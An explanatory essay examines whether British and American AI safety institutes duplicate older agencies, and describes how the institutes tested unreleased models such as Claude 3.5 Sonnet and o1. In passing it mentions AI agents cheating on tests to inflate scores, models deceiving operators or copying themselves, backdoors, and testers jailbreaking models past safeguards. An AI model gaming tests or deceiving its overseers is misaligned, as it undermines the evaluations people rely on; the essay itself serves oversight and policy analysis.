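# Do AI safety institutes duplicate existing agencies and regulators?

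## What AI safety institutes are and which public bodies came before them

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests the most advanced AI models. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and several other governments followed. Neither institute can block a model's release or fine its developer. Their work is mostly technical. Staff examine new models, often before their public release, and report their findings to the developer and the rest of government.

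Both countries already had agencies for technical standards, computer security, consumer fraud and the safety of particular products, so critics have asked almost since the institutes were founded whether they duplicate existing work. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), an early survey of the institutes, listed possible redundancy with existing institutions among analysts' criticisms.

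### Four terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The newest model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT is an example, while the model behind the original 2022 version no longer qualifies. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 for the first international AI Safety Summit used a similar definition in their joint declaration, which described frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

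Pre-deployment testing means testing by someone outside the developer before a model's public release. For example, OpenAI might send an unfinished model to the US institute, whose staff would try it on hacking problems. The developer can then change the model or add protections while few people have it.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, testers might give the model a program with a security hole and record whether the model finds the hole and writes working code to exploit it. Checking whether a hospital's chatbot gives patients sound advice is different because it assesses one product in one setting.

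Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. A commercial chatbot will normally refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe because its developer trained it to, and a separate filter may also block the answer before it reaches the user. Safeguards complicate capability evaluations because a tester cannot tell from a refusal whether the model lacks the knowledge or was trained to withhold it. Testers therefore often want a version with weaker safeguards.

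### Two foundings in one week

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that it would become a permanent institute, according to the technology secretary's letter to the House of Lords, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). The institute launched on 2 November, at the close of the Bletchley summit.

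The new body belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator", is not responsible for decisions to release models, and does not aim to certify any system as safe. The department wanted a public tester for two main reasons. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, where outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that touch on national security also require sensitive knowledge that, in the department's view, only governments have. DSIT promised that the institute would work with existing organisations "to avoid duplication".

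The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It had probably moved there by 23 September 2026, when the Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The American institute dates from the same week as the British one. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and two days later the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support the department's duties under that order. The department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute a broad brief that covered standards for the safety, security and testing of models, standards for authenticating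 AI-generated content, and test environments where researchers could study emerging risks. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, chose Elizabeth Kelly as the first director, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. No act of Congress created the institute, which made it easy for a later administration to redirect.

Neither institute has licensing power. An AI developer needs no approval from either institute before it releases a new model, unlike a drug company, which needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new medicine. Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements with developers, and what they can test before release depends on what those developers give them.

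### The US institute's names, agreements and directors

In August 2024 the US institute signed its first such agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under these memoranda of understanding, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

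Besides early access to models, these memoranda give testers a waiver of the companies' terms of service, according to NIST's slides for an advisory committee (NIST, 2026). The waiver lets staff "jailbreak" a model (trick it past its safeguards) and probe it for security flaws. The two sides also share results confidentially, which helps the developer repair its safeguards but keeps part of the work from the public.

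On 3 June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) narrowed the institute's work on risk and expanded its work on competition. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to assess adversaries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, follow the international AI race, and represent the United States against "burdensome" foreign regulation. The new mission no longer included authenticating AI-generated content.

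However, the institute stayed inside NIST, kept its voluntary agreements and continued to test models. Lutnick also made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. This matters for any argument about duplication because it gave developers one office to approach first.

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The new agreements also support testing in classified environments, whereas the 2025 mission had put the institute in charge of unclassified evaluations. The older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic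 continued on renegotiated terms, and a spokesperson confirmed the updated memoranda in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

The director's post was less stable. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director in April 2026 and reportedly held the post for four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head as well.

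In autumn 2026 the institute got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The mission hardly changed this time. The task list on the institute's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the June 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

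*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press investigation dated 8 November, found that the institute still had no permanent director. Two former officials anonymously told the AP that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If they are right, the institute's working chain of command no longer matches its formal place under NIST. The AP also reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on model safety had stopped appearing. On 24 November, however, the institute released new draft guidance for public comment.

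The institute has been short of money throughout. It receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. Araujo and colleagues reported the same amount for 2024/25, when the institute had around a dozen staff. Its funding has therefore not grown, while the number of companies sending it models has risen from two to five.

### Five functions

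Araujo and colleagues sort the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations central to all three. Comparing the institutes with older agencies requires finer categories, because each agency's work resembles a different part of the institutes' work.

1. Testing models. Staff run capability evaluations and try to defeat safeguards. The US institute concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. DSIT's original plan for the UK institute also covered effects on society, such as manipulation and bias, and loss of control, as when a model deceives its operators or copies itself. Some models need no agreement at all. In April 2026 the US institute evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose developer had published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

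2. Research on measurement. Many AI evaluations, NIST has warned, do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. The US institute has studied how AI agents cheat on standard tests to get higher scores, which makes them look more capable than they are. DSIT worried about the opposite error, in which evaluators underestimate a system.

3. Voluntary guidance. The institute in Washington publishes recommended methods that nobody has to follow. One draft, the subject of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers tests that a computer runs and scores. The draft of 24 November, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced, deals with "uplift": how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it.

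4. Contributing to standards. An agency can write guidance by itself, but a technical standard usually comes out of a committee in which companies and national delegations negotiate the text. The US institute works on standards with other parts of NIST, above all its Information Technology Laboratory. The UK institute's founding brief was lighter here, and spoke of supporting more standardisation in evaluation.

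5. Coordination within and between governments. The US institute chairs a taskforce of federal agencies, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose experts can join its evaluations. It also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to help evaluate AI at the point of purchase. Abroad, the US and UK institutes have worked on joint exercises, NIST reports, and the UK institute took on the secretariat for an international scientific report on advanced AI under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

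### The older bodies

The American agencies that critics most often have in mind are these:

- NIST, part of the Commerce Department and more than 120 years old, develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate industry.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure defend their networks.
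- The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works against their spread.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes action against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, and enforces competition law.
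- Sectoral regulators have legal power over one industry or kind of product, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does over cars, which it crashes in tests before publishing the data and setting national safety standards.

Several of these agencies already take part in the US institute's work. In March 2026, the members of TRAINS besides the institute were the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), the Department of Energy, the Pentagon, the NSA and the government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health. The FTC and the car-safety regulator were not members.

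## The argument premise by premise, and what counts as duplication

In its short form, the case against AI safety institutes is that governments already have agencies for this work. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The institutes' functions can be listed.
2. For each function, some existing body has a mandate, meaning legal authority or an official instruction to do the work.
3. That body already performs the function, or soon would have done so without an institute.
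4. Doing the work twice costs more than it yields.

If all four premises are true, the institute is unnecessary. None of the critics discussed below sets out all four. Most defend one or two, and several are arguing about something else.

Whether the first premise holds depends largely on how finely one divides the work. A critic who treats "AI safety" as a single function will find a dozen agencies that do it, but a defender can reply that very few test whether an unreleased model, with its safeguards removed, can help someone make a nerve agent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, met the same problem when it counted federal programmes for science and mathematics education. *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), GAO's guide for people who review government programmes, compares two such counts. GAO counted 209 programmes in 13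 agencies in 2012, and a committee of the Obama administration, using a different definition of a programme, counted 252 in 11 agencies the following year. The five functions in the previous section (testing models, research on measurement, voluntary guidance, standards and coordination) are a compromise, fine enough to separate testing a model from writing advice about it and broad enough that an older agency could plausibly match one.

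The second premise is about law, and it is hard to assess because mandates are broad. An instruction to protect power grids from cyberattack might seem to cover testing a model that can carry out cyberattacks. Read that way, some existing mandate will cover almost anything the institutes do. If the critic must instead cite an instruction that mentions testing AI models, the premise will often fail, because many of the mandates are older than the models.

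The third premise is partly a prediction. Nobody can observe what NIST or the National Security Agency would have done after November 2023 if the Commerce Department had not founded an institute. The best evidence is what those agencies were doing, planning and hiring for at the time. Later evidence is harder to use because other agencies' experts can join the US institute's evaluations. An agency that is good at testing models in 2026 may have learned some of that skill from the institute, so its ability is weak evidence that the institute is redundant.

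The fourth premise is a comparison of duplication's drawbacks and benefits. Duplication uses public money and developers' time, and the two agencies would compete to hire scarce specialists. The sums are small in the American case, so a critic would do better to stress the competition for specialists. The benefit is that a second tester may catch what the first one missed. People who agree on the first three premises can still disagree about this one.

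### Abolish it, fold it in, or give it no new powers

Even a sound version of the argument leaves open what a government should do. Critics draw three conclusions, and each needs different support.

Abolition is the hardest conclusion to support. All four premises must hold for every function, because an institute with even one useful task of its own has a reason to exist, though perhaps at a smaller size. Other agencies must also be able to take over the institute's work without a gap, a premise critics tend to leave out.

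In *On the US AI Safety Institute*, published in Hyperdimensional in early 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that if the federal government closed the institute, it would have to build the same capacity somewhere else, going to a lot of trouble "to replicate an existing governmental function". He thought the government obviously needed to know whether frontier models could help malicious people cause catastrophes. A White House memo from the first day of the second Trump administration had prompted his argument. It suggested that agencies consider firing staff still in their probationary period, which included virtually everyone at the institute because it was barely a year old. The mass firing did not follow.

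This reverses the duplication argument. By 2025 the institute already had staff and signed testing agreements with developers, so a replacement would be the duplicate. Ball's view is useful evidence because the essay is otherwise critical of AI safety policy and calls the Biden administration's definition of AI safety "hopelessly broad". But the reply works only for functions that no other agency could already perform, and Ball assumed this without checking each agency. It would not persuade a critic who believes the NSA already had the same capacity.

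Folding the institute into another body is a milder proposal, because its supporters accept that the work is worth doing and dispute only who should do it. They therefore have to show that the new host would do the work at least as well, but not that it already does it. In Britain, where the institute is part of a central government department, folding it in could mean transferring it to a security agency. The American institute is already inside NIST, so the proposal could mean either spreading its staff among NIST's laboratories or moving them out of NIST altogether.

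Some people who want the institute to be stronger support the second option. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in 2026, lists proposals to write the institute into law, multiply its budget several times, separate it from NIST, or move it to another department. Nobody who proposes these changes thinks the institute's work is redundant. So a call to move the institute is weak evidence of duplication unless the person making it also says that the new host already does that work.

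In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists made a different proposal for using existing bodies. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, gave the NSA and other agencies work on benchmarking AI models. The proposal would bring in federally funded research centres such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have past projects in AI and cybersecurity and already work with the agencies named in the order. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. This is a better argument than pointing to a mandate, because it gives reasons to think the centres could do the work and do it independently. However, it is still an argument about what they could do, since past projects in AI and cybersecurity are not the same as experience testing frontier models.

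The weakest conclusion is that the institute should get no new powers. A person can hold it while believing that the institute does useful work nobody else does. It requires only that existing laws can deal with the harms AI causes, so that another regulator would add little. It is consistent with keeping the British and American institutes as they are, since neither is a regulator. Much of the American criticism supports only this conclusion.

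### Adam Thierer and the 436 federal departments

In March 2024, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, asked a House subcommittee to build on the government's existing powers, sector by sector, and to avoid an entirely new regulatory structure for AI (Thierer, 2024, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*). Agencies were already applying product recalls, civil rights laws and the law on unfair and deceptive practices to AI in their own fields. The federal government, Thierer noted, has 2.2 million civilian workers in 436 departments. He argued that Congress should "give those existing agencies and processes a chance to work" before it added another bureaucracy or a licensing system.

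That is a claim about AI regulation in general, though out of context it reads like the second and third premises of the duplication argument. Thierer opposed licensing (an "FDA for algorithms", after the agency that approves medicines) and parts of President Biden's executive order, namely its use of a 1950s law on defence production to control AI development and its encouragement of the Federal Trade Commission. The testimony itself does not mention the US institute, which was then less than five months old. An enclosure praises NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks as an example of the flexible approach Thierer prefers.

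The tools on Thierer's list also apply later in a product's life than capability evaluations, which test what a model could do before anyone has used it. Agencies can recall a product only after somebody has sold it, and can enforce deceptive-practices law only after a company has misled somebody. Civil rights statutes give no agency a reason to find out whether a model can write working attack code. So even if Thierer is entirely right about harms from AI products, his claim doesn't show that the institutes' best-known function duplicates existing agencies' work.

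Eighteen months later, Thierer addressed the institute directly, telling a House Judiciary subcommittee in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025) that NIST and the renamed US institute should oversee the safety and security of frontier models. He said Congress could give them "additional authority and funding" to do so. This time he was arguing against state regulation. More than 1,000 AI bills were pending around the country, and he wanted Congress to stop states from regulating frontier models, partly because state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. States could still punish harmful uses of AI under their ordinary laws. He also proposed a standing working group under NIST and the institute to settle other AI questions between federal and state governments, such as common definitions for child-safety rules.

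At the hearing, Representative Laurel Lee asked about the proposal to give the two bodies more authority over standards for frontier models. According to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, Thierer answered that the change would put responsibility where the expertise was. The same summary uses the word "duplicative" for the rules of different states, not for the two bodies.

Thierer may have changed position between the two hearings, or he may have had different opponents in mind. In his 2025 testimony, he assigns the uses of AI to existing laws and frontier models to a federal technical body. He rejects all three conclusions against the institute, including the mild one about new powers. People who cite his "436 departments" line against the institute are using an argument he directed at something else.

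### Two critics who thought the work was new

Other critics of the US institute complained of nearly the opposite of duplication. In October 2024 Paul Winfree, a budget official in the first Trump administration, attacked it in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*. Winfree mainly objected that Congress had neither created nor funded the institute. Its $10 million came from a fund for modernising government technology, which Winfree said was not meant to pay for a new regulator. Large technology companies were then lobbying Congress to write the institute into law, and Winfree took this as a sign that they wanted to choose their own regulator.

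Winfree never argues that another agency was already doing the institute's work. The objections are to its legality, its staff and its allies. The article also wrongly describes the institute as a regulator, and some of the alarm depends on that description. It still makes a fair constitutional point, that a president had set up a body with large ambitions without a vote in Congress, but this would be equally true of an institute that duplicated no other agency's work.

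Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, worried that NIST's reputation would suffer if it had to judge particular AI systems. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity*, McBride (2024) pointed out that NIST owes its influence to a century of politically neutral measurement science, and that companies and political factions would have an incentive to influence its verdicts on AI systems. McBride saw early signs of trouble in press reports, based on anonymous sources, that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the appointment of the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano to a senior post at the AI safety institute.

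McBride's objection makes sense only if evaluating specific models was a departure for NIST. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (December 2024) also treated it as one, describing NIST as an agency best known for the physical sciences that Biden had asked to do "something quite different". A briefing paper for a House Science Committee hearing (2026) lists NIST and the institute separately, with NIST developing guidance and frameworks and the institute testing the most advanced American and foreign models. The paper describes their roles after the institute had existed for two years, so it cannot show what NIST would have done without one.

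The objections that the institute was an unprecedented regulator, or that it pushed NIST into work that endangered its neutrality, are hard to reconcile with the claim that it repeated what NIST had always done. Winfree called the agency new, but a new agency can do old work. McBride thought that model evaluation was new to NIST, but it might still have been routine at the NSA or in the Energy Department's laboratories. Neither writer contradicted himself, since neither claimed that the institute was redundant. Their articles count against one form of the duplication argument, in which NIST was already testing frontier models. Any overlap with other agencies has to be checked separately.

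McBride did not want the institute closed, either. McBride ends the article by granting that the institute has a role and that NIST is probably a good home for it, provided politics stays out.

### The Senate dispute of 2024

Congress came closest to deciding the institute's place in government in the summer of 2024, when the Senate Commerce Committee took up the Future of AI Innovation Act. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, wrote the bill to give the institute a statutory basis. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, opposed it. The dispute would have been a natural occasion to argue that the institute duplicated other agencies' work.

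In an opening statement reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Senator Cruz instead described companies that exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government, and then applaud "a new bureaucracy" that will protect them from competitors. The trade news site MeriTalk reported a further complaint, that Biden's order had put NIST in charge of guiding other agencies and industry towards standards "by which to regulate AI". This objection is more serious because NIST's voluntary guidance can become binding if a regulator later adopts it, so a body without powers may still shape the rules. However, it is an argument against the institute's influence, and a body that merely repeated others' work would have little influence.

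Cruz also proposed replacing the whole bill. According to Axios, the substitute would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's order and similar documents, and required Congress to approve any major AI rule from the Commerce Department. It would also have barred federal agencies from engaging with the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. None of these provisions would have transferred the institute's functions to another agency. The committee approved the Cantwell and Young bill by voice vote on 31 July, with one of Cruz's smaller amendments added.

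The clearest concern about duplication came from the sponsors of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). Their substitute text would have required the commerce secretary to ensure "no duplication" between the work under that part of the bill and the activities of the Energy Department's research arm, including its national laboratories, and of "relevant industries". The clause did not name the Federal Trade Commission, the cyber agencies or the car-safety regulator. The sponsors evidently thought the most likely rival was the network of laboratories that already had supercomputers and weapons scientists.

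Their answer was for NIST and the Energy Department to run a joint testing programme, using existing solutions as far as practicable and, if necessary, the laboratories' classified facilities to examine threats such as autonomous hacking and biological weapons. The mention of industry is odder, because independent tests are partly meant to repeat and check a developer's work. A strict ban on repeating industry's work would defeat part of that purpose.

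The bill also gave the institute no new enforcement authority, and the institute was to assess models using information that was public or volunteered by companies. Someone who opposed only new powers could therefore have voted for it.

Two days before the vote, some fifty companies, trade groups, universities and nonprofits, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged the leaders of the relevant committees to put the institute into law. They presented it as the way NIST would continue its usual work with industry, chiefly through a consortium of more than 200 organisations. They thought firms without the means to design their own AI tests would benefit most. They did not mention the testing of unreleased models. Their case does little to show that the institute isn't redundant, because writing voluntary guidance with industry is the function NIST was most likely to have performed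 without it. NIST had published its AI risk framework before the institute existed.

The bill did not become law. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that the 2023–2024 Congress had failed to pass any big package on AI, and that the institute's staff were continuing their national security work on frontier models while bracing for firings. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had sponsored the House version, promised to try again (Baksh, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*, February 2025). According to MeriTalk, in 2026 he was preparing a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, that would also give the institute a basis in law.

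### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

People often say "duplication" when they mean that several agencies have something to do with AI. GAO uses three terms for three degrees of shared work:

- Fragmentation means that more than one agency works in the same broad area of national need, and there is room to improve the service.
- Overlap means that agencies or programmes have similar goals, pursue them through similar activities, or serve similar recipients.
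- Duplication means that two or more agencies do the same activities or provide the same services to the same recipients.

Suppose one agency advises hospitals on defending against hackers who use AI, while an institute measures how well new models can hack. The field is fragmented, but the two jobs have little in common. Now suppose an intelligence agency also measures how well models can hack. If it briefs military commanders while the institute reports to the developer, their work overlaps. If both run the same tests on the same model and give the same results to the same developer, one is duplicating the other's work.

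GAO's wording is somewhat unclear about whether doing the same activity for different recipients counts as duplication. For AI testing, it makes sense to require both the same service and the same recipients, because a finding that never leaves a classified network cannot help a developer repair its safeguards. This stricter reading makes duplication harder to prove, and it excludes the real waste that occurs when two teams build the same test from scratch for different recipients. The agencies could avoid that waste by sharing the test, and neither would need to close.

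GAO's definitions of the three terms describe only how far programmes resemble each other. An auditor has to find out separately whether the effects are good or bad, and should ask, among other things, whether the overlap was intentional, "such as to fill a gap", and whether it is still justified.

GAO's 2014 review of product safety, which covered eight agencies, found both benefits and risks in having several agencies oversee one field. The car-safety regulator and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, both had rules for hand-held infant carriers that parents also use in cars. Agencies told the auditors that this kind of arrangement made oversight more thorough because each brought its own expertise. With some recreational boating equipment, however, it was unclear whether the Coast Guard or the Commission was responsible, and the auditors warned that unsafe products might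 escape regulation. The number of agencies in a field therefore doesn't show whether they are repeating each other's work or leaving a gap.

The remedies also vary. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) repeats that it may be "appropriate or beneficial" for several agencies to work in one area when the task is large or complex. Thirteen agencies have overlapping efforts against consumer scams, and GAO recommended a common strategy led by the FBI. GAO favours consolidating payroll and travel services among fewer providers because these services are much the same in every agency. A critic who wants to merge or abolish an AI safety institute needs to show that its work is more like payroll than like fighting scams.

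### Four tests for an existing body

The second and third premises both concern what an older agency could and did do. A critic, or a defender, can check them by putting four questions to that agency:

1. Mandate: did a law or an official instruction allow or require it to do this work?
2. Expertise: did it have people and tools capable of the work?
3. Access: could it obtain the models it needed, including unreleased ones, and sometimes with safeguards reduced?
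4. Record: had it actually done the work?

The answers can differ by function and change over time. The important dates are late 2023, when the institutes began, and June 2026, when the White House gave the NSA a larger role in AI testing. An agency that failed one of the tests for duplication in 2023 may pass it in 2026.

Only some functions depend on a developer granting access. An agency can write voluntary guidance without seeing an unreleased model, and it can download and test a model like DeepSeek's. To test a closed model before release, however, it needs the developer's consent, and one agency's access does not automatically pass to another. The U.S. Senate bill would have made this explicit by allowing only the institute and the company concerned to see confidential material that the company volunteered under the institute's provisions. Other agencies would have received at most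 aggregated information with identifying details removed. A second agency that wanted to test the same model would have had to make its own arrangements.

The record is the strongest evidence of the four, because an agency that has done the work must have had the expertise and access for it. It is also the hardest to check from outside. The US institute published some of its evaluations. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited the institute's published research on security vulnerabilities in a letter about reports that officials had told the institute to stop publishing. Intelligence agencies publish much less, so the absence of a public NSA evaluation from 2024 does not prove that the NSA evaluated nothing.

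An agency's mandate does not guarantee it access to the AI models it has reason to examine. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials enough that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. CISA, the infrastructure-security agency, had as much reason as any civilian agency to examine the model. Yet weeks after the release it still had no access, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

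CISA passed the first test if its mandate is read broadly. It failed the third because it had no access to that model, so it could not have built up a record of testing it. It is unclear whether CISA passed the second, since knowing how criminals break into a hospital's network helps in measuring a model's hacking ability but does not replace practice in evaluating models. Someone who looked only at the mandate would have counted the function as covered, even though CISA could not run the model.

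The episode is limited evidence for the other side. IFP wants a more capable US institute, and the episode involved only one model over a few weeks. If CISA lacked only access, an agreement with Anthropic would have fixed that more simply than a separate institute. But if CISA also lacked people who could test a frontier model, the agreement would have achieved much less.

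## What the institutes' testing of unreleased models involved

CISA went weeks without access to Mythos, while the UK's AI Security Institute tested a preview version in spring 2026. The institute reported that the model was the first to complete its simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute needed Anthropic's permission to run those attempts, as well as a network built for the purpose, software that lets a model operate a computer, and results from older models for comparison.

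Two joint reports that the US and UK institutes published in late 2024 show how such a test works. One covers an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other covers OpenAI's o1. Newer models have long since surpassed both, so the scores are out of date, but the stages of testing are still a good guide to what another agency would have to do.

### From agreement to report

Neither institute can demand an unreleased model, so a test begins with an agreement. Companies accepted the idea of government testing at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and the UK institute had begun testing unreleased models by 5 February 2024, according to a progress report listed in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. In a post included in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the UK institute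 had also tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. The US institute started later, signing its first agreements that August and finishing its tests of the upgraded Sonnet within two months.

The developer then gives the testers access to an unfinished version of the model for a limited period. In their technical report on o1, the US and UK institutes warned that their version lacked some of the protections planned for the public one (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers adjusted their software to help it recover from errors, and noted that a better-tuned version might score higher on many tests. An early test therefore measures a model somewhat different from the one the public will use.

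Next, the testers chose which risks to examine. For Sonnet, they chose biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. For o1, they chose the same areas except safeguards. They included AI development partly because a model that cannot hack might still help someone build one that can. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and findings as they went. The UK institute did not publish its biology results for either model.

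Some of the tests were question sets. For biology, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. It chose five of the eight sections, with 1,166 questions on subjects such as DNA sequences, laboratory protocols and figures in research papers. In two sections the models could use software for analysing sequences, because the human experts who had answered the same questions had similar tools.

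Other tests treat the model as an agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model replies with a command, and the software runs it on an isolated virtual computer and sends back the result. The model then proposes its next step. This continues until the model succeeds or reaches a limit, which was 100 messages in the American hacking tests. Most of the hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. A computer can score these automatically by checking whether the model found the string.

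Before the full run, staff tried a separate practice set of tasks and read the transcripts for faults in their own set-up. This stage takes much of the skill, and some faults still get through. In the Sonnet test, the UK institute had already run the full set of hacking tasks when it corrected a programming tool that was timing out. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that fixing this and another fault improved the model's performance. A tester who missed these faults would have underestimated the model.

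The testers gave each model ten attempts at every hacking task. Their main measure, Pass@10, is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in those ten attempts. This measure is generous: a model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of solving it at least once in ten. Allowing repeated attempts is reasonable for hacking, because attackers can usually tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it has not.

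When Sonnet could not complete a task alone, British experts sometimes gave it hints or corrected its course to find out how much human help it needed. On one difficult task with three security flaws, the model reliably found two, which a score of zero would have hidden, but it could not complete the central part of the attack even with extra hints.

The institutes needed comparisons to interpret the scores, so they ran the same tests on models already on sale, including Sonnet's predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o. A new model that can do no more than one the public has used for months probably adds little risk. They also compared the scores with human performance. People with doctoral-level training had answered the LAB-Bench questions, and the American hacking challenges came from competitions that had recorded how long the fastest team took. Estimates of how long an expert would need for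 the British software tasks came largely from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Finally, the institutes gave their findings to the developer before the model's release. They published the Sonnet report four weeks after the model came out, and the o1 report 13 days after. Both reports state that their results do not indicate whether a model is safe or ready for release.

At least in the United States, most evaluations do not lead to a public report. The US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's list of the institute's publications to June has only about twenty entries, and most of those are guidance, agreements or events. So outsiders could read only a small part of the work even before the reported halt to publication that month.

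### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The table gives the main scores from the two tests. By December the institutes were comparing o1 with the upgraded Sonnet, among other models.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking, "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
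| UK: hacking, "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The 36% given here for o1's apprentice-level score matches the technical report's detailed results and the summary page, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The technical report also gives the score as 46% in one place.

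Most of these differences are small, and some are smaller than the measurement error. The upgraded Sonnet's scores rose between two reports, most likely because of chance and small changes to the tests. In the November report, it solved 32.5% of the American hacking challenges and 36% of the British apprentice-level ones. In the December report, which included the released version as a comparison, it solved 35% and 46%. There were only 13 or 14 apprentice-level tasks, so one more success adds about seven points, and a ten-point gap is weak evidence that one model is better at hacking than another.

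The clearest new ability was in cryptography. According to US AISI and UK AISI, o1 solved every American challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptographic ones that none of the others solved. It solved one of those three on all ten attempts, which is hard to attribute to luck.

Both models were still far from expert hackers. Neither solved any of the American challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. Both also failed most tasks at the apprentice level of the British scale, which represents one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. The scale goes up to the skills of a well-resourced state, but the British institute had few tasks above apprentice level and none at the two state levels. The tests could therefore show that these two models were limited, but would have been little use for measuring a very strong one.

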